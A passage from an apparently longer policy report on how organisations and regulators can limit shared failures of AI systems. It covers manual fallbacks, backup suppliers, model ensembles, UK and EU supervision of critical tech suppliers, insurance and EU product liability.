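Officers also need the current rules, blank forms and telephone numbers, either on paper or on a computer that doesn't rely on the cloud service that has failed. If that service also holds the claim files, they need copies of those too. Someone has to enter the decisions made on paper into the system later, without paying anybody twice. The office should name a manager who is allowed to switch the AI off, because staff may otherwise spend the first day waiting for permission. A drill on an ordinary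 busy day would test this better than one everyone has prepared for.

Financial firms already have duties of this kind. British regulators require them to identify their important services, set the longest tolerable disruption for each, and show that they can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. The EU's DORA has similar requirements. The AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, but it doesn't set a minimum number of people who must be able to do the work by hand.

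A manual fallback means paying people to do work that the office bought software to do, and their decisions can be worse than the model's. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a delay causes, so an office that sends routine letters may not need one. Nobody has compared what happens to claimants at offices that hold drills and offices that don't. The case for drills rests on incidents such as Waymo's, in which the human backup existed but was far too small.

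### Fallbacks for machines

Paper procedures don't work for power station equipment that must react within seconds. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia and other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. They advise operators to keep people responsible for safety, add AI failures to their existing safety procedures, and make sure equipment can run or shut down safely without the AI. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run a plant manually, and that large language models are almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions.

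A power plant could follow this advice by letting a trained model suggest settings while a simple controller with fixed rules keeps pressure and temperature within limits. If the model stops responding, the controller keeps the plant at safe settings. The main drawback is that the plant runs less efficiently during that time. The controller should also run different code on a different machine, or one bad update could disable both.

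The guidance is voluntary and based on long-standing safety engineering rather than on trials with AI. That basis is reasonable, since a fixed pressure limit works regardless of why the model's output exceeds it.

### A second supplier

A second supplier can either stand by in case the first one fails or check the first one's work. A standby helps during an outage if it has spare capacity and runs in a different cloud, but it doesn't help with a mistake that nobody has noticed.

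A second model's value as a check depends on how many errors it shares with the first. Suppose the large office's model wrongly refuses 100 claims a day, and a second, equally accurate model makes 40 of the same mistakes. The models disagree about the other 60, and about 60 more that only the second model gets wrong. Officers can easily review those 120 claims by hand. The 40 shared mistakes still go through, and officers may trust them more because two models agreed. If the models shared all 100 mistakes, the office would be paying for a second model that caught none of them.

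Accuracy improves or stays the same, provided officers settle the disagreements well. Audits take more work because an investigator has to examine two models and the officers' choices between them.

DORA requires financial firms to consider how concentrated their suppliers are before signing an important contract, but it doesn't make them buy from two. The EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to remove obstacles to switching since September 2025, but a customer that wants a backup model must still pay to keep it tested and ready.

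Shelby recommends connecting products to models through a common interface, which makes it much easier for a firm to switch suppliers. But the interface then becomes another shared component. LiteLLM was such an interface, and the criminals who tampered with it could steal the keys to every model a company used.

### Combining several models

An office could instead have three models decide every claim by majority vote. The vote removes many mistakes that only one model makes, but not mistakes that models share. An attacker also usually has to fool two models rather than one.

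The effect on outages depends on whether the system needs every model to be working. If each of three models is available 99.5 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, a system that needs all three will be down for about 131 hours a year, compared with about 40 minutes for one that can continue with any two. The 40-minute figure is realistic only if the models run in separate clouds, and the program that counts the models' votes could still fail.

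Competitors would have to contribute their models or data to a common system to build the kind of pooled algorithm that did best in Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations. Auditors could then inspect a single ranking, but explaining why a particular person was rejected could be much harder, because the reason might lie in how several models' scores combined.

### Random selection

Randomness can spread opportunities more widely even when every employer uses the same model. Suppose five employers share a ranking and each interviews 100 people. If they all invite the top 100, the person ranked 150th gets no interviews. If each instead invites the top 80 and draws the other 20 by lot from the next 200, that person has a 10 per cent chance with each employer and a 41 per cent chance of at least one interview.

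The employers lose some accuracy. If half the people ranked 81st to 100th are suitable, compared with 45 per cent of everyone in the draw, each employer interviews one fewer suitable person out of 100. That seems a small loss, particularly when the model's scores can't reliably distinguish the 90th person from the 150th. Hedden and Raghavan mention that different draws might also help employers fill their vacancies, because employers that share a ranking may all pursue the same few candidates.

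However, randomness doesn't create more jobs, so just as many people miss out. Philosophers disagree about whether fairness depends on people's chances in that case.

Lotteries are a bad way to decide who receives a benefit, because anyone who meets the legal conditions has a right to the money and nobody else should get it by luck. A benefit office can still choose claims at random for a person to check. Those checks can find mistakes that all the models share, provided that officers don't see the models' answers first. Auditors can repeat the random selection only if the office records how it made the draw.

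### A limit on one vendor's share

Hedden and Raghavan note that Creel and Hellman have suggested making it illegal for one company or its algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. Geer and colleagues made a similar proposal for operating systems in 2003. If each vendor's share were limited to 50 per cent, an outage at one would stop at most half of a sector's decisions, and other vendors might be able to take over some of them.

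The limit would achieve nothing if it applied only to the vendors named in contracts, since rival vendors can rent the same model. A regulator would have to measure the share of decisions that depends on each model and cloud provider, and the kind of register it would need for this doesn't yet exist outside finance. Even then, different models might make many of the same mistakes.

The limit would also make decisions less accurate for customers who had to leave the best vendor. Suppose a vendor whose model is wrong 1 per cent of the time makes 600,000 of a sector's million yearly decisions, and its rival is wrong 1.5 per cent of the time. Limiting each vendor to half the decisions would move 100,000 of them to the rival and cause 500 more errors a year. It would also raise the awkward question of which customers have to leave, and auditors would have more systems to examine.

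A milder approach is for governments to divide their own contracts. If 25 states need benefit systems, they could split the work among more than one firm without forbidding anyone to buy a particular firm's product. That would protect people where the government is the customer and give rival suppliers enough business to survive. A legal limit on private companies looks premature until somebody measures how independent the rivals' errors are.

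### Regulators that supervise suppliers directly

A bank has little power to make a cloud company improve its backups. Britain and the EU therefore let financial regulators directly supervise the most important suppliers, which Britain calls critical third parties.

The British Treasury designates the suppliers. The Bank of England, its supervisor of banks and insurers (the Prudential Regulation Authority, or PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee them together. A designated supplier must manage the risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* adds that regulators can require a supplier to test how it would handle particular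 disruptions, assess itself and accept reviews by outside experts.

In the EU, three European authorities choose the suppliers under DORA, and one of them leads the oversight of each. The two systems compare as follows:

| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | Nine | 19 |
| First designations | July 2026 | November 2025 |
| Main powers | Gather information, investigate, make and enforce rules | Request information, investigate, inspect, make recommendations, impose penalties in some cases |
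| Specialist AI developers on the list | None | None |

Britain first designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply financial data, software and payment services (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The EU's list also includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

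OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither list. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. With less than a month left, the government has designated only cloud providers. European officials said at a conference in Paris on 2 December that specialist AI developers would probably meet their criteria in future, but gave no timetable. One of them, Marc Andries, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

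Some models may already fall partly within the rules, because banks can rent them through the designated clouds. Google sells Gemini this way, for example, and Amazon sells Claude. But British oversight applies only to particular services that matter to the whole financial system, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. It also concentrates on keeping those services running, so a regulator could check that a data centre has backup power without learning that a model running there misjudges part-time workers.

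Suppliers cause a third of ICT failures at the EU's financial firms, according to the first annual report on these incidents (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). We don't yet know whether supervision will reduce that share. The British system has been running for less than five months, and even a bad supplier can go that long without a serious outage.

There are good reasons to doubt how much regulators can do. The EU planned to start with about 30 supervisors, fewer than two for each company on its list of critical providers, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about regulators' control over cloud providers, even though the list includes some of their European subsidiaries.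 The engineers who could fix a fault may work for the parent company in America.

A list can also leave out a supplier that turns out to matter. On the day the EU published its list, an outage at Cloudflare, a network company that wasn't on it, disrupted websites around the world. Morgan Lewis (2025) suggests that supervisors could reach such companies indirectly, by examining how the designated suppliers manage their subcontractors. The EU updates its list every year, so a fast-growing AI developer could wait months to be added.

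Supervision also costs money. British regulators are seeking views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If suppliers pay, they may pass the cost on to their customers. Banks may also prepare less because they assume that a regulator has checked the supplier. Both systems leave banks responsible for their own contingency plans, which is right in principle but needs enforcing.

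Both systems also cover only finance. If the county benefit office rents from the same cloud provider as a bank, it would gain from any fix the regulators secured for all the provider's customers. But it couldn't ask the regulators to examine a service that only benefit offices use.

### Whether existing rules are enough for AI

Designation applies to suppliers, but their customers also have duties. Shelby argued in July 2026 that financial firms often fail to apply these duties to AI, even though British and European resilience rules cover it just as they cover databases. According to Shelby, one department checks whether a model is fair and accurate while another plans for outages, and the two rarely share records. A firm can therefore approve a model after careful tests without finding out whether an important service could keep running if the model became unavailable.

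Firms normally express the disruption they can tolerate in hours, but Shelby proposes that they also set a limit on errors. For example, a lender's model might start to misjudge applicants because the lender has moved into a new market. It would still answer every application on time, so a limit in hours would not detect the problem.

The large benefit office could do this by having staff recheck 200 random decisions a day. If they normally find four mistakes, the office might set its limit at 12, because chance alone would produce that many on fewer than one day in 1,000. Once mistakes reached the limit, the office would need a faster fallback than manual work, which would leave 8,500 claims a day to pile up. The quickest option would often be to return to the previous version of the model, if the contract requires the supplier to keep it available.

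Breeden had already defended the Bank of England's approach in April, in reply to the Treasury Committee's complaint that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. The Bank prefers rules that apply to any technology, because AI changes quickly and detailed rules could soon be out of date. Its 2023 principles on managing the risks of models deliberately included points relevant to AI. Breeden wrote that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the financial system, but that the risk could grow rapidly. The Bank has left open the possibility of further rules. Sheldon Mills of the FCA has said that Britain should review whether general-purpose models themselves need regulating (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*).

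These positions overlap, since Shelby also wants firms to use the existing rules. Neither shows how many firms do. Shelby's paper is a conceptual argument without data, and the industry's approval, which Breeden cites, is weak evidence that the rules are strict enough. The Bank's later survey supports Shelby's concern, because only about a quarter of firms claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had bought. For finance, a new law seems less urgent than clear guidance that firms must set a limit on errors, followed by inspections to check whether they have. Hospitals and benefit offices have no equivalent rules.

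### Why insurers avoid simultaneous claims

Insurance can pay for some of the remaining damage, but shared failures make it expensive. The insurer in the earlier example has 1,000 customers, who make $10 million of claims in an average year, at $1 million per claim. The insurer must keep far more money ready if all its customers could claim at once.

If claims are independent, $20 million covers them in all but about one year in 600. The insurer collects $10 million in premiums and needs another $10 million from investors. If investors want a return of 8 per cent, each customer pays about $10,800. If one fault would cause all 1,000 claims, the insurer needs $1 billion. Investors must provide $990 million of that and, at the same rate of return, want $79 million a year. Each customer then pays about $89,000 for cover against the same average loss.

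Insurers usually solve this problem by sharing risks with insurers in other regions, since a flood in Texas doesn't cause one in Japan. This works less well for AI because customers on different continents could make claims for the same reason. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' foundation models account for more than 80 per cent of deployments.

Some insurers are therefore withdrawing cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. Trout and colleagues want insurers to offer explicit cover for AI agents, but advise them to exclude risks they can't yet insure, such as losses from a failure at the company that supplies the model. A business could then be insured against its own chatbot's mistakes but not against a supplier's failure that affects many businesses at once.

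Governments could cover the largest losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which held up construction projects and grounded aircraft until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, a sudden withdrawal of AI cover could likewise turn $100 billion of direct damage into several trillion dollars of lost output. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks. Trout and colleagues also suggest that AI developers could set up a jointly owned insurer. This would make the companies responsible for shared faults pay more of the cost, which seems fairer than making taxpayers pay all of it.

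Insurance can also prevent some damage. In 1894, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products, because faulty wiring was burning down the buildings they insured. An AI insurer could charge less to a hospital that tests its fallback every year. This works only if the insurer checks how its customers manage their risks. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risks adequately. In another survey, only a fifth of businesses said they had a mature system for governing AI agents.

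### What changes in European product liability

Liability law decides who must pay when there is no insurance, and whom an insurer can pursue after paying a claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under rules from 1985. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

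Suppose a hospital buys a new sepsis alert, and a faulty update makes the alert miss a patient who then loses a leg. The patient can claim from the alert's maker. If the fault lay in another company's model, the patient may be able to claim from that company too. The maker remains responsible for updates under its control, and for failing to provide security updates that the product needs. It owes no less if a hacker exploited the defect.

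Patients can rarely examine a model themselves, so courts can order companies to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the patient shows that this is likely. Companies can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove that defence for some products.

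The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it wouldn't help a woman recover a disability benefit that a faulty model had denied her, or compensate an applicant whom every employer had rejected. A business that lost three days' income in an outage would have to rely on its contract, and cloud contracts often offer little more than a discount on the next bill. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

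The threat of claims gives suppliers a reason to test updates, but it is too early to tell whether the revised rules make AI products safer. A supplier may also not have enough money to compensate everyone it harms. One with €5 million that owes €50,000 to each of 1,000 people can pay only a tenth of what it owes. Small suppliers may leave the market because they can't afford the risk of such claims, and their customers would then move to the same few large companies. Requiring suppliers of high-risk products to hold insurance would help victims, but only if insurers were willing to sell it.

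### Matching measures to failures

The measures differ in which kinds of failure they can limit:

| Measure | Attack | Mistake | Loss of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual fallback | Helps if staff can still open the files | Helps once somebody notices | Keeps urgent work going |
| Fixed-rule controller for machines | Limits dangerous actions if it is separate from the AI | Limits dangerous settings | Keeps equipment safe |
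| Second supplier on standby | Helps if the same attack doesn't work on both | Helps once somebody notices | Helps if it has capacity and a separate cloud |
| Second model as a check | May catch an attack that fools only one model | Catches mistakes that the models don't share | No help |
| Combined models | Harder to fool, but still one system | Removes many mistakes that the models don't share | Helps if the system can run with one model missing |
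| Random selection of applicants | Makes cheating less certain to work | Spreads rejections among more people | No help |
| Random checks by staff | May reveal an attack | Finds mistakes, including shared ones | No help |
| Limit on one vendor's share | Limits how many customers one attack reaches | Limits how far one vendor's mistake spreads | Leaves other vendors running |
| Supervision of suppliers | Can improve suppliers' security | Little help at present | Should help, but remains unproven |
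| Product liability | Covers injury and private property | Covers the same harm, but not a refused benefit | Rarely helps, as most losses are financial |
| Insurance | Pays unless the policy excludes it | Pays unless the policy excludes it | Often excludes or limits failures at a shared supplier |
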